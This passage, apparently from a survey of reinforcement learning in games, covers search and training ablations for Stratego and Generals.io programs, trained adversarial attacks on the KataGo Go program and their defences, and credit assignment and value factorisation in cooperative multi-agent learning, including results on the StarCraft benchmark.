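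where ρ is the reference policy from training. This is a single step of magnetic mirror descent, applied to one position. Suppose two moves are equally likely under π and ρ, and the search values one of them 0.02 higher. The new policy plays that move 71% of the time.

Sokota and colleagues measured the effect of each part in games against other programs. The times are for one H100.

| Search | Seconds per move | Elo |
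|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004 | 2095 |
| Full: 40 steps, 1,000 continuations | 1.26 | 2218 |
| 10 steps, 1,000 continuations | 0.46 | 2189 |
| 10 steps, 200 continuations | 0.26 | 2169 |
| Full, with hidden pieces guessed as if the opponent played at random | 1.07 | 2148 |
| Full, without the reference policy | 1.26 | 2174 |
| Full, without the tie to the trained policy | 1.26 | 1733 |

The full search adds 123 points, enough to score about 67% against the version without search. A search that takes a fifth of the time gives more than half of that gain. The smaller differences in the table are uncertain, because the 95% interval for the full search runs from 2177 to 2266.

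Removing the tie to the trained policy makes the program far worse than it is with no search. In the example with two moves, the odds would change from 71:29 to about 22,000:1 because of a difference of 0.02 in value. With 25 legal moves, each value is estimated from only about 40 continuations, so a difference of that size can easily be due to chance. Sokota and colleagues also point out that the opponent in these continuations plays like the move network, so an unrestrained search adapts to that network's quirks, which other opponents don't share.

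Training Ataraxos without search saved more than 8,000 GPU-years of computation, because search would have taken 1.26 seconds for each of 208 billion steps. AlphaZero needed that kind of computation because its network learned by imitating the search. Ataraxos's search amounts to one more training update, so it can improve the policy only by a limited amount, however long it runs.

### What happens without each part

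Sokota and colleagues also retrained Ataraxos with parts removed, without changing the other settings. In comparisons over three random seeds, the falling learning rate, the fading penalty and advantage filtering all made a material difference to performance. Retuning the other settings might have recovered some of the loss, so these tests show how much the finished design relies on each part but not how well a different design could do.

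A single run with random set-ups instead of learned ones improved much less over time. Random set-ups are weak, and they also skewed what the move network learned about where pieces were likely to be. Another run, without distributed training, had a learning curve of the same shape as the full run's but well below it, so the large amount of hardware mattered, even though it was cheap by earlier standards.

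To check for cycling, Sokota and colleagues played 22 saved versions from the main run against each other. Later versions generally beat earlier ones, which is evidence against cycling but doesn't rule out weaknesses against other kinds of opponent.

### Barrage, Hanabi and dou dizhu

The same techniques worked in three other games with even less compute. Training for Barrage Stratego, a faster version with eight pieces a side, took about 1,200 H100-hours. Without search, the program won 50-game series against the players ranked third in the world (36 wins, 12 losses) and fourth (29 wins, 17 losses). It also beat Niemeijer, ranked first, by 26 to 21, a margin that could easily be luck. With search, it then beat him by 31 to 14. Two series of this length are too few to tell how much of the improvement came from search, although Niemeijer had already had 50 games to learn the program's style.

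Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and the team can score up to 25 points. For each team size, Sokota and colleagues trained the networks in three days on a single L40, a cheaper GPU. In the five-player game, the share of perfect scores rose from 27% to 58% when all the players used search. The partners were always copies of the same program, so the scores don't show how well it would play with other partners.

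In dou dizhu, two "peasants" play as a team against a "landlord". After 224 H100-hours of training, Ataraxos beat PerfectDou, the previous best program, by an average of 0.20 points a game. Sokota and colleagues suggest that search helps the peasants most, by improving their coordination, but their figures barely support this. Against the version without search, adding search gained the peasants 0.12 points and the landlord about 0.10, with a standard error of almost 0.04 on each.

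### Generals.io with plain PPO

In Generals.io, each player starts from one square, the "general", and spreads across a grid, gathering armies. Players see only their own territory and the squares next to it. Both sides move at once, twice a second, and whoever captures the other's general wins. Like StarCraft II, the game rewards long-term investment and deception, but it is simple enough to simulate with little compute.

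In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) asked whether the elaborate opponent pools of earlier projects were necessary. They trained their agent with PPO against only its current self, using an entropy bonus that shrank during training. The agent received 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and nothing for capturing land or building armies. Training took seven days on four H200 GPUs, or 672 GPU-hours.

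A player that moves at random almost never finds a distant general, so the agent would have had almost no early wins to learn from. Straka and colleagues therefore started with the generals two to six steps apart and moved them further apart as the agent improved, up to the full distance of at least 17 steps.

They then entered one frozen version on the public ladder for two months. It won 946 of 1,147 rated games and finished first in all ten weekly standings. It won 70% of its games against human players rated 100 or more, the top of the ladder. It beat the two highest-rated humans 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

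Ladder ratings depend on how much weight recent games get, so Straka and colleagues recalculated them in six ways from all 173,776 ranked games of those months. The agent came first each time, but under the method that favoured recent games most, at least one other player matched or exceeded its rating in a quarter of the resampled histories. The agent's long record against the best player is stronger evidence that it is superhuman.

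The original agent has since slipped to second place, according to Straka (2026) in *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, an account of the project. Straka adds that others have built on the released code and that some of their agents are arguably stronger.

### Averaged weights, filtering and shaped rewards

Straka and colleagues deployed a running average of the network's weights over roughly the last thousand rounds, which takes almost no extra compute. In three large runs, the averaged network was weaker than the latest network for the first few thousand rounds but stronger at every later check, by a mean of 65 Elo points. After 39,000 rounds its lead was 32 points, equivalent to winning about 55% of games. Ataraxos also used averaged weights, which performed as well as the latest network or better and varied less between seeds.

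Straka and colleagues found that filtering helped only by making training rounds quicker, a different benefit from the one Sokota and colleagues found. They trained 20 agents for 24 hours each, keeping 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the moves. On average, the agents trained on filtered moves finished 150 to 250 Elo points ahead of those trained on all moves, but they were about level after the same number of game turns. Keeping 25% also made training less reliable, and one of the five agents in that group ended below every agent trained on all moves.

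The two programs apply the filter differently, which may explain the disagreement. Ataraxos makes the same number of updates per round with or without the filter, but filtering cuts each batch to a quarter of its size or less. The Generals.io agent keeps its batches the same size, so if the filter keeps a quarter of the moves, the agent makes a quarter as many updates. Learning as much per game from fewer updates is also a benefit. Nobody seems to have tested both ways of filtering in the same game.

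Both findings on schedules fit the view that the learning rate has to fall by about the right amount and that the exact path matters less, though they too look contradictory. Sokota and colleagues, who call the learning-rate schedule crucial, removed the decline altogether in their Stratego tests. Straka and colleagues changed only the shape of the curve in Generals.io and got similar results from three combinations of schedules. The Generals.io evidence is thin, with one run per combination.

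Shaped rewards, which give the agent credit for gaining land and armies during the game, still helped at small training budgets. After 24 hours on one GPU, agents with shaped rewards led by about 150 Elo points. After 48 hours the average lead was about 90, with two of the four pairs level and the other two still far apart. Straka and colleagues expect the gap to narrow further with more training. That is plausible, but they didn't run a full-size agent with shaped rewards. They have shown that superhuman play in this game doesn't require shaping, but shaping may still help at that scale.

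### Faster simulators and fewer samples

Both projects moved the game simulation onto the GPU. A conventional set-up simulates games on CPUs and sends every position to the GPU that runs the network, so the two lose time waiting for each other. The Stratego simulator is designed to simulate about 10 million moves a second. It also saves memory by reconstructing past positions on demand instead of storing them.

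The Generals.io simulator reaches 42.8 million turns a second on one H200 GPU, about 4,900 times the peak rate of its predecessor on a 64-thread machine. The new code is 78 times faster than the old on that machine, and the rest of the speedup comes from running on the GPU.

Faster simulation shortens a whole training run by a much smaller factor. The Generals.io agent trained for about 40 billion turns, which would have taken the old simulator 52 days on one 64-thread machine. The new simulator is thousands of times faster and takes about an hour at most on four GPUs. The run still took seven days, because running and updating the network fills nearly all the time, so training became only about eight times faster. In Stratego, simulating 208 billion moves at the target rate would take less than six hours of a week-long run. Speeding up simulation further would save very little time in either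 game.

Cheap simulation mainly allowed Generals.io agents to train on more experience. Straka describes the group's earlier agent, which learned from only 143 million samples. It began by imitating 16,320 human games, then used shaped rewards and a small pool of opponents, and reached the ladder's top 25. Its successor used none of these three aids and trained on several hundred times as many samples. In Stratego, by contrast, a stronger program needed a thirty-fourth as many games as an earlier one. Training costs can therefore fall even when the number of games rises, and a method that is cheap to run in a fast simulator may be no use where each game takes real time.

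These prices also leave out most of the development work. The experiments that Straka and colleagues list took about 3,550 GPU-hours in total, five times as many as the final run used, and they don't list every trial. They were also able to borrow settings from Ataraxos, including its unusual gradient limit of 0.267. Sokota and colleagues give only the cost of the finished run.

### Strength without a measure of exploitability

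Both games are too large for anyone to calculate exact exploitability. Stratego has about 10³³ starting set-ups per player, and Generals.io has hundreds of possible moves on each of several hundred turns.

A trained attacker would give at least a lower bound on exploitability, but neither Sokota and colleagues nor Straka and colleagues report training one. The closest substitute is the games people played against the frozen programs. Niemeijer had 20 games of full Stratego to find a weakness, and the best Generals.io player had 256 and won 67. Neither found a reliable way to win. An attacking program could play millions of games against a frozen copy, and a university laboratory could afford such a test at the prices these projects paid.

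## Attacks on superhuman game programs

Researchers trained opponents purely to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. These opponents won nearly every game against it, although they play Go so badly that amateurs beat them. KataGo's developer and the researchers have since tried several defences, but newly trained opponents defeated each one.

### What an attack measures

The attacker trains against a frozen copy of the program, so the program can't correct a weakness while the attacker learns to exploit it. If the attacker wins a share w of its games, playing both colours equally often and without draws, the program's exploitability is at least 2w − 1. A win rate of 97% gives a lower bound of 0.94, and a win rate of 56% gives 0.12. A win rate below 50% gives a negative bound, which is uninformative because exploitability is never negative.

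Even a low win rate can be evidence of a flaw in the program under attack if the attacker is otherwise a weak player. An attacker that won by playing better Go would show only that a stronger program is possible. The attackers in this section beat KataGo, which beats top professionals, but they lose to amateurs. This is another example of the rock-paper-scissors pattern.

Unlike an exact calculation of exploitability, a failed attack is weak evidence of a program's robustness, because the attacker may have trained too briefly or predicted the program's replies badly.

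### A quick test in poker

In 2017 Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling introduced local best response, a poker attacker that needs no training. Before each action it does the following:

1. It works out how likely the program is to hold each possible hand, given the program's policy and its actions so far.
2. It considers folding, calling and a few sizes of bet.
3. It estimates what each option would earn if both players then only checked or called until the end of the hand, and picks the best.

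Real hands don't continue that way, so the attacker misses many better plays. Even so, leading programs for two-player no-limit hold'em lost more to the attacker than they would have by folding every hand, which loses an average of three quarters of a big blind per hand. The programs' strategies approximated an equilibrium of a simplified game, similar to the one used for Pluribus, but were far from an equilibrium of the full game. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* notes that the method relies on shortcuts specific to poker, so an attack on a Go program has to learn its strategy.

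### Training an attacker against KataGo

The attackers in that paper, first posted in 2022, could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. They trained much as KataGo does, with two changes. First, an attacker learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. Second, its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, instead of assuming that KataGo would play as the attacker would.

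The attackers started from random play, so they would have lost every early game against the finished version of KataGo. The researchers therefore trained them first against old, weak versions and switched to a stronger one whenever an attacker won more than half its games. Later they raised the number of visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move.

The earliest attack exploited the rules for ending a game. A Go game ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules that KataGo trained on, stones still on the board count even if they could not have survived further play. The attacker held one corner and left scattered stones elsewhere. KataGo, playing without search, passed as if those stones were already dead. The attacker then passed too and won on points. After its last move, KataGo's network predicted a win by 135 points on average, but KataGo lost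 by 86 once the attacker passed. This attacker won 99.9% of its games after training with 0.13% of KataGo's compute.

This attack could be called a technicality, and a simple rule against early passing stopped it completely. It also shows that an attack's failure can be misleading. When KataGo used eight visits per move, the attacker won only 15% of games if its search assumed that KataGo wasn't searching, but the same trained network won 88% with an accurate simulation of KataGo's search.

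### The cyclic attack

The researchers then repeated the training against a KataGo with the passing rule in place, and the new attacker found a weakness in the play itself. In Go, connected stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures the group by filling every empty point next to it. These points are the group's liberties. The attack goes roughly like this:

1. The attacker builds a small group and lures KataGo into surrounding it, so that KataGo's stones form a closed ring.
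2. The attacker surrounds the ring from the outside.
3. It makes the capture certain before KataGo defends, and then takes the whole ring.

Losing that many stones usually decides the game. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

The table shows the attacker's results against KataGo without the passing rule. By the researchers' estimate, KataGo is already superhuman with 128 visits.

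| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last figure comes from only 50 games, so it could be off by about 12 percentage points either way. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so search is not a practical defence. Timbers and colleagues had won 65% of games against a copy of AlphaZero that used 800 simulations per move, but that copy had never played a human, so its strength was uncertain.

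Training the cyclic attacker took about 2,200 GPU-days, or 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The attacker played less than 2% as many training games as KataGo had, but the later games took a lot of compute because KataGo used up to 131,072 visits per move. An earlier version of the attacker, with about half the training, won 94% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move.

More search helps KataGo. The researchers took ten positions in which it had made the losing move with 1,600 visits. It chose a correct move in two of them with 5,000 visits and in eight with 500,000. The attacker partly made up for this by setting longer traps. When KataGo used little search, the capture came about 6 moves after its last chance to save the game. When it used ten million visits, the gap was about 8 moves.

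#### People using the attack

Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player on the research team, learned the attack by studying the attacker's games and used it without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked KataGo bot on the KGS server, and beat it after giving it nine handicap stones, which are free moves at the start. A professional with that advantage would beat almost anyone. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero, another open-source program, when each used 100,000 visits per move.

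Other players have since used the same ring attack to beat Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. A person can adapt the attack to a new program, but the trained attacker had learned to beat only KataGo. It did much worse against other programs, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These figures probably understate how vulnerable the two programs are to the attack, because the attacker's search still modelled KataGo's replies.

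### Three defences

Wu, KataGo's developer, began training the program on the problem in December 2022. At first, 0.08% of its self-play games started from positions with a ring under attack. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo using only 32 visits. The researchers then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of games against KataGo using 4,096 visits.

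In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later KataGo networks and two further defences. The table lists their results alongside the earlier ones.

| Program attacked | Attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Cyclic, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
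| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger rings | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic, retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

The 65% and 56% win rates come from different attackers against different networks, so comparing them doesn't show how much search or five more months of training helped. *Beyond the Board* (2024), the research group's own summary, reports a fairer comparison, in which the attacker that won 65% of games against the December network won 27% when the same network used 65,536 visits.

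In the gift attack, which involves no ring, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the capture. A group of the attacker's stones that had seemed dead then survives. Training this attacker took only 6% of the compute used to train KataGo, though the attacker did worse than the cyclic attackers when KataGo searched more.

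#### Repeated rounds of attack and defence

The attackers in the nine-round defence resemble the exploiters in AlphaStar's league. In each round, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo on a mix of games, 18% against the latest attacker and the rest ordinary self-play, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. With a modest amount of search, the final version lost only a few percent of games to the attackers it had trained against.

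The attacker from the last round still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, using about a quarter as much compute as its target. A separately trained attacker, with less than 5% of the compute, won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Anyone who had run only the 4,096-visit test might have concluded that the program was safe at high visit counts, even though the first attacker won far more often at sixteen times as many visits.

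Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against them. A program that can already beat every professional may therefore need much more training before it is hard to exploit, with most of the compute used to find attacks.

#### A different kind of network

KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer combines information from neighbouring points on the board, whereas each layer of a vision transformer can connect any two points directly. Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer to play Go through self-play and estimated that it reached the level of top humans at 32,768 visits. At 65,536 visits, it still lost 78% of games to an attacker retrained against it. The original attacker, which had not been trained against the transformer, won 2.5% of games when the transformer used 512 visits.

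#### Work since 2024

A network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers has done better, in a narrower test. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues had the original attacker play 30 games from each of 24 positions that already contained rings. The mixed network lost 24% of these games, compared with 70% for a purely convolutional network of the same depth. They didn't train a new attacker against the mixed network, and every earlier defence had also done well until someone trained a new attacker against it.

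It is unclear whether KataGo's 2025 and 2026 networks still have the weakness, since the newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an undated interview, still lists circular groups among the things Go programs struggle with. Lantz's *Go Lives* describes players posting positions that KataGo misreads so that its developers can train it on them. This corrects known errors, but the 2024 results give little reason to expect it to stop a new attack.

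### Unseen positions or a missing concept

Self-play may never reach the positions in which KataGo loses. Two copies of KataGo seldom build large rings around each other's living stones, so the network has little training in judging them. Wu favours this explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*. He adds that rings vary enormously in their size, the space inside them and the state of the groups on either side, and that what the network learns from ordinary fights doesn't carry over to them.

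Alternatively, the network may be unable to represent the relevant features of a ring of stones. Wu has also proposed a theory of this kind, described in *Go has been un-solved*, in which KataGo may have learned a way of counting liberties that works for groups that branch like a tree but fails when the stones form a loop. For example, a rule that passes counts from stone to stone could count the same liberties again each time the counts went round the loop.

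The evidence goes against the strong version of this second idea. The vision transformer doesn't depend on passing information between neighbours, but it still lost to rings. Ordinary KataGo networks also learned to handle the rings they trained on. When the researchers compared two positions that differed by one stone, which completed or broke a ring, a few of the network's internal signals differed strongly. Training on rings changed those same signals, so the network can at least distinguish the two positions.

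Lack of practice doesn't explain everything either. The nine-round version of KataGo played 18% of its games against attackers that build rings, but it still mishandled slightly different rings, although people find all of them about equally easy to handle. Ju and colleagues tested networks trained on a million human games without any self-play, and the convolutional one lost most of its games from ring positions. Good human players rarely build such rings either, which fits the idea that the training data cause the weakness. The mixed network learned from the same games and lost a third as often, so network design must matter too.

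The most likely explanation combines the two, with self-play producing few examples of rings and the networks generalizing too narrowly from each one. The gift attack has a similar explanation. Wu points out that the rule against repetition almost never changes the right move, and that in these positions the network's predictions are the same whichever version of the rule it is given as input.

According to both papers, training against a varied pool of opponents, or with methods designed to approach an equilibrium, might remove such weaknesses. Neither paper includes a test of this in Go, and the Stratego programs that used equilibrium methods have not yet played against a trained attacker.

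### Whether rare weaknesses matter

Go players used KataGo as a sparring partner and analysis tool from 2019, and the researchers who found these weaknesses know of nobody who exploited them earlier. The attacks may not matter much in practice, because a program's results depend on the opponents it meets, and a player studying an ordinary game loses little if KataGo misjudges a shape that never comes up. Finding the cyclic attack also took thousands of GPU-days and a copy of the program to practise on.

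That effort, however, is needed only once. In the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a player points to a report that a 5-kyu amateur, a club player far below professional strength, used the attack successfully. The attack also worked against programs whose networks the researchers had never queried. The objection was therefore sound until someone looked for an attack, but within months it no longer held for anyone facing opponents who wanted to win.

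This argument has some force if a program's owner can retrain it after each new attack, because blocking a known attack is fairly easy. It is much weaker if the program is never retrained, or if even a few losses before it is repaired would be unacceptable.

### Shin Jin-seo's handicap match

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo by two games to one. He started each game with two extra stones, worth about 17 points according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报. Some headlines, such as PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, omit this handicap. Shin also had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during Shin's turns.

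Shin lost the first game heavily, then won by 4.5 and 11.5 points. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) describes the deciding game as a quiet contest for territory, in which Shin avoided fights and protected the early lead. It also quotes a Korean newspaper that called the result remarkable because KataGo had beaten professionals overwhelmingly at the same handicap.

The match gives a rough measure of how far KataGo is ahead of the best human in ordinary play. The result does not establish a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability in an even game, because Shin began with a large lead and used no known flaw. Shin needed two extra stones to win by playing good Go, while Pelrine gave a KataGo bot nine extra stones and still beat it by using the ring.

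## Experiments with teams and several players

In a fully cooperative game all agents receive the same reward, so none gains by exploiting another the way attackers exploited KataGo. But an agent can't easily tell whether its own action or a teammate's earned the reward, and this gets harder as the team grows. An agent can also play almost perfectly with copies of itself and then fail with partners that trained separately.

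### Noise from teammates

Credit assignment means working out which agent's action caused a shared reward. Suppose each of N agents tosses a coin to decide whether to work or idle. The team earns 1 for each agent that works, and every agent receives the team's total. Working always adds 1 to an agent's reward, but that reward also includes its teammates' contributions, whose total has a variance of (N − 1)/4.

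The agent can compare its average reward when it worked with its average when it idled. In a team of N agents, the standard error of this comparison after n rounds, half spent working and half idling, is √((N − 1)/n). Reducing it to 0.25 takes 16 rounds with one teammate and 1,600 with 100 teammates. Dividing the reward by the size of the team doesn't help, because it shrinks the signal and the noise equally.

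This seems to conflict with the sample bound for V-learning, which doesn't grow with the number of agents if each has the same number of actions. That bound is for rewards scaled from 0 to 1, with the tolerated error ε on the same scale. With 101 agents, one agent's work is worth about 0.01 on that scale, so a team in which everyone idles counts as an equilibrium for ε = 0.1.

Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, proved a general version of the variance argument. They compared a learner that judges its action by the value of the whole joint action with one that knows the average value of each of its own actions. The first learner's gradient estimate has extra variance of at most

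(N − 1) × a² × b² / (1 − γ²)

where a is the largest advantage that any single agent's action can have, b limits how sharply the policy responds to its parameters, and γ is the discount factor. This is an upper bound, so the noise need not grow that fast in every game, but the coin example shows that linear growth does happen.

In principle, a counterfactual baseline removes the noise from teammates. It subtracts what the team would have earned on average if this agent had chosen again while its teammates' actions stayed the same. In the coin example, working then scores +½ and idling −½, whatever the others do. Kuba and colleagues proved that with this baseline the bound on the extra variance no longer contains N.

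The proof assumes that the critic, the network that predicts the value of each joint action, is exact. In practice, the critic has to learn those values from the same shared rewards. COMA, the method that introduced the counterfactual baseline in 2018, has done badly in many later tests, and it still did badly with a better critic network in a 2025 comparison on StarCraft battles.

The agent's own random choices also add noise. Kuba and colleagues give an example in which an agent chooses among three actions with probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10% and values of 2, 1 and 100. With COMA's baseline, the variance is 1,015. A baseline that gives more weight to the rare actions reduces it to 673.

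### A reference state from an engineering model

Some engineering problems come with a model of what a well-run system looks like, such as how much work each server should have. Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, use such a model to give each agent its own learning signal. Their method changes the advantage in an ordinary policy-gradient update to

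(1 − α) × usual advantage − α × (system state − reference state) · (effect of the agent's action on the system state)

where α sets the weight of the guidance. Suppose the reference load of a server is 10 jobs. If an agent sends one job to a server that then has 12, the guidance term is (12 − 10) × 1 = 2, and the action's advantage falls by 2α. If the server then has 7 jobs, the advantage rises by 3α. The teammates' other choices barely affect this number.

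The theory needs three assumptions:

- Each quantity in the system state changes by a limited amount per step, however many agents there are.
- The reference state does not depend on the agents' policies.
- Moving the system towards the reference always improves the team's expected reward.

Yang and Liu prove that, if the policies are also flexible enough, the guidance does not change the points where learning can settle. They also prove that, with the best choice of α, the variance of each agent's gradient estimate stays bounded as the team grows.

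The third assumption, that every step towards the reference helps, is strong because it implies that the reference is the best possible state. The engineering model therefore has to provide an outline of the answer before training starts. Yang and Liu acknowledge that problems without such a model need another source of guidance.

The variance result also depends on α approaching 1 for large teams. In a one-step congestion game, the ordinary gradient's measured variance was 8.9 with 5 agents and about 5,700 with 1,500, while the guidance term's variance levelled off at about 2. The large experiments fix α at 0.9, which leaves (1 − 0.9)² = 1% of the ordinary gradient's variance. For the congestion game with 1,500 agents, that would be about 57, and it would still grow with team size.

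With ten agents assigning jobs to servers, the method reached a reward of −9.7, while two standard methods reached about −29 after training for 2.5 times as many episodes. With two agents, all three methods did about equally well. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from better credit assignment and how much from having the engineering model at all. With 1,500 agents, the learned policies scored −10.41, close to the −10.66 of a simple central rule that sees every server, so the achievement is largely that they matched the rule without a central controller. Training at that size took about 35 minutes on a laptop.

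### Training together, acting alone

Geng, Pateria and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Up Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Large Agent Teams and Long-Horizon Tasks*, describe three ways to organise a team's learning, including fully independent agents and a single central controller. Independent agents are easy to add, but each has to learn while the others' behaviour keeps changing. A central controller avoids this problem but has to choose among all the joint actions, and it can settle on plans in which some agents do nothing useful.

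Most research uses the third way, centralised training with decentralised execution. During training in a simulator, the learning program has access to every agent's observations and often the full state of the game. Once trained, each agent's policy uses only that agent's own observations. A robot team could train this way in a laboratory and then work without a radio link.

#### VDN and QMIX

Value factorisation makes a joint value function usable by agents that act separately. Value decomposition networks (VDN), from 2017, estimate the value of a joint action as a sum:

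Q_total = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Q_N

Each term depends on only one agent's observations and action. If every agent picks the action that maximizes its own term, the team maximizes the total without comparing joint actions.

A plain sum is more than this requires. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe QMIX, which combines the agents' values with a neural network under one condition:

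∂Q_total / ∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i

QMIX combines the agents' values into a team value with a mixing network whose weights cannot be negative. Raising one agent's value therefore never lowers the team's, so the agents' separate choices still give the best joint action. A second network sets the weights from the full state, which is available only during training.

The condition means that an agent's ranking of its actions can't depend on what its teammates do at the same moment. *QR-MIX* (2020) gives a game that breaks it:

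| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays A** | 12 | −12 | −12 |
| **Agent plays B** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **Agent plays C** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

Action A is the best reply to A and the worst reply to B or C. Every row and column averages −4, so if the agents sample all nine cells equally often, VDN's best fit is −4 in every cell, which gives all the actions the same value.

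*QR-MIX* concludes that neither VDN nor QMIX can learn the best joint action here. That is slightly too strong for QMIX. It can't represent the actual table, but it could represent one with 12 in the top left corner and −6 everywhere else. If all joint actions are sampled equally often, this fits better than any monotonic table that ranks A last for both players. QMIX can still fail because agents that have drifted towards B and C hardly ever see the 12. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise finds that monotonic methods sometimes solve non-monotonic games but struggle when the rankings conflict strongly.

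Researchers have tried looser conditions than QMIX's. QTRAN, from 2019, can in theory represent many more games than QMIX, but Rashid and colleagues found that it performed poorly on complex tasks because its training objective is hard to optimise. *Beyond Monotonicity* (2025) drops QMIX's restriction on the weights. It relies on agents mostly choosing the actions that look best to them, which keeps their separate choices consistent with the joint choice. This method finds the best action in payoff tables where standard QMIX fails.

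#### Independent PPO and MAPPO

PPO needs very little change to work with teams. In independent PPO, each agent's policy and value estimate use only that agent's observations, while in multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) the value estimate also uses information about the whole game. The value estimate is needed only during training, so the trained agents act on local observations in both versions. Agents of the same kind usually share one network, so each agent learns from the experience of all of them.

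For several years, most researchers preferred methods like QMIX, which reuse stored games, because they expected PPO to need more data. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) tested this on four sets of cooperative tasks, using a desktop machine with one graphics card.

### The StarCraft benchmark

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) became the standard test for such methods. It covers only small battles, whereas AlphaStar played the full game of StarCraft II with one central program. Each SMAC agent controls one unit, sees only part of the battlefield, and fights alongside 1 to 26 teammates against the game's built-in opponent. When Rashid and colleagues introduced the benchmark, QMIX beat independent Q-learning, VDN and COMA, with the clearest gains on the harder maps and in teams with several types of unit.

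More elaborate methods followed, each with further reported gains. Yu and colleagues then found that PPO with a few careful settings (MAPPO) did at least as well as QMIX on most maps. With the same number of samples, MAPPO matched or beat RODE, a more complex method that assigns roles to agents, on 10 of the 14 maps they compared. The table gives median win rates on some of the harder maps.

| Battle | MAPPO | Independent PPO | QMIX |
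|---|---|---|---|
| 5 marines against 6 | 89% | 88% | 76% |
| 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | 88% | 84% | 9% |
| 6 zealots against 24 zerglings | 100% | 98% | 84% |
| 27 marines against 30 | 94% | 70% | 39% |

QMIX's 9% is also partly due to tuning, since other researchers soon reported near-perfect scores on most maps with a carefully tuned QMIX. By 2022, simple methods of both kinds had almost solved the benchmark. The close match between MAPPO and independent PPO was odd, because the tasks were supposed to test how well a method uses shared information.

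#### Winning without looking

In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained policies that received only the time step and the agent's number, so an agent couldn't see its enemies, its teammates or its own health. These blind policies won as often as normal ones on several maps, including one with eight units a side. There were only four maps where no blind policy learned to play well.

This was possible because units always started in the same places and fights unfolded in nearly the same way, so a memorised sequence of moves was enough. In a second test, Ellis and colleagues tried to predict QMIX's value estimates from the time step alone. The typical error was 5–10% of the average value for most of a battle. Much of the progress on SMAC may therefore have been in finding good fixed sequences of moves, which is an easier coordination problem than the benchmark was meant to pose.

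SMACv2 randomises each team's unit types and starting positions and gives units their true sight and attack ranges. Policies that receive no observations fail on all its maps. QMIX and MAPPO won roughly half their battles against equal numbers and very few with 20 units against 23. Both methods did badly on an optional harder version that hides an enemy from every agent except the first to see it, so teammates have to infer what that agent knows.

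#### Results by team size

Ellis and colleagues found no general change in difficulty between 5, 10 and 20 agents, but later results show that team size matters more for some methods than for others. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces MACA, which mixes three baselines: one averages over the agent's own action, one over all agents' actions, and one over the actions of the agents whose behaviour is most closely linked to its own. The table gives the paper's win rates after ten million steps, averaged over StarCraft's three races.

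| Method | 5 against 5 | 10 against 10 |
|---|---|---|
| MACA | 72% | 71% |
| MAPPO | 50% | 44% |
| PPO with QMIX-style mixing | 53% | 34% |
| Independent PPO | 50% | 32% |
| COMA | 5% | 1% |

MAPPO and independent PPO perform about equally well with five agents, as they did on the original maps. With ten, independent PPO's wins fall by more than a third and MAPPO's by about a tenth. This fits the variance argument, although larger battles also differ in other ways. MACA's larger network explains little of its lead. With that network but MAPPO's type of baseline, MACA won 56% of the ten-agent Protoss battles, compared with 53% for MAPPO and 76% for the full method.

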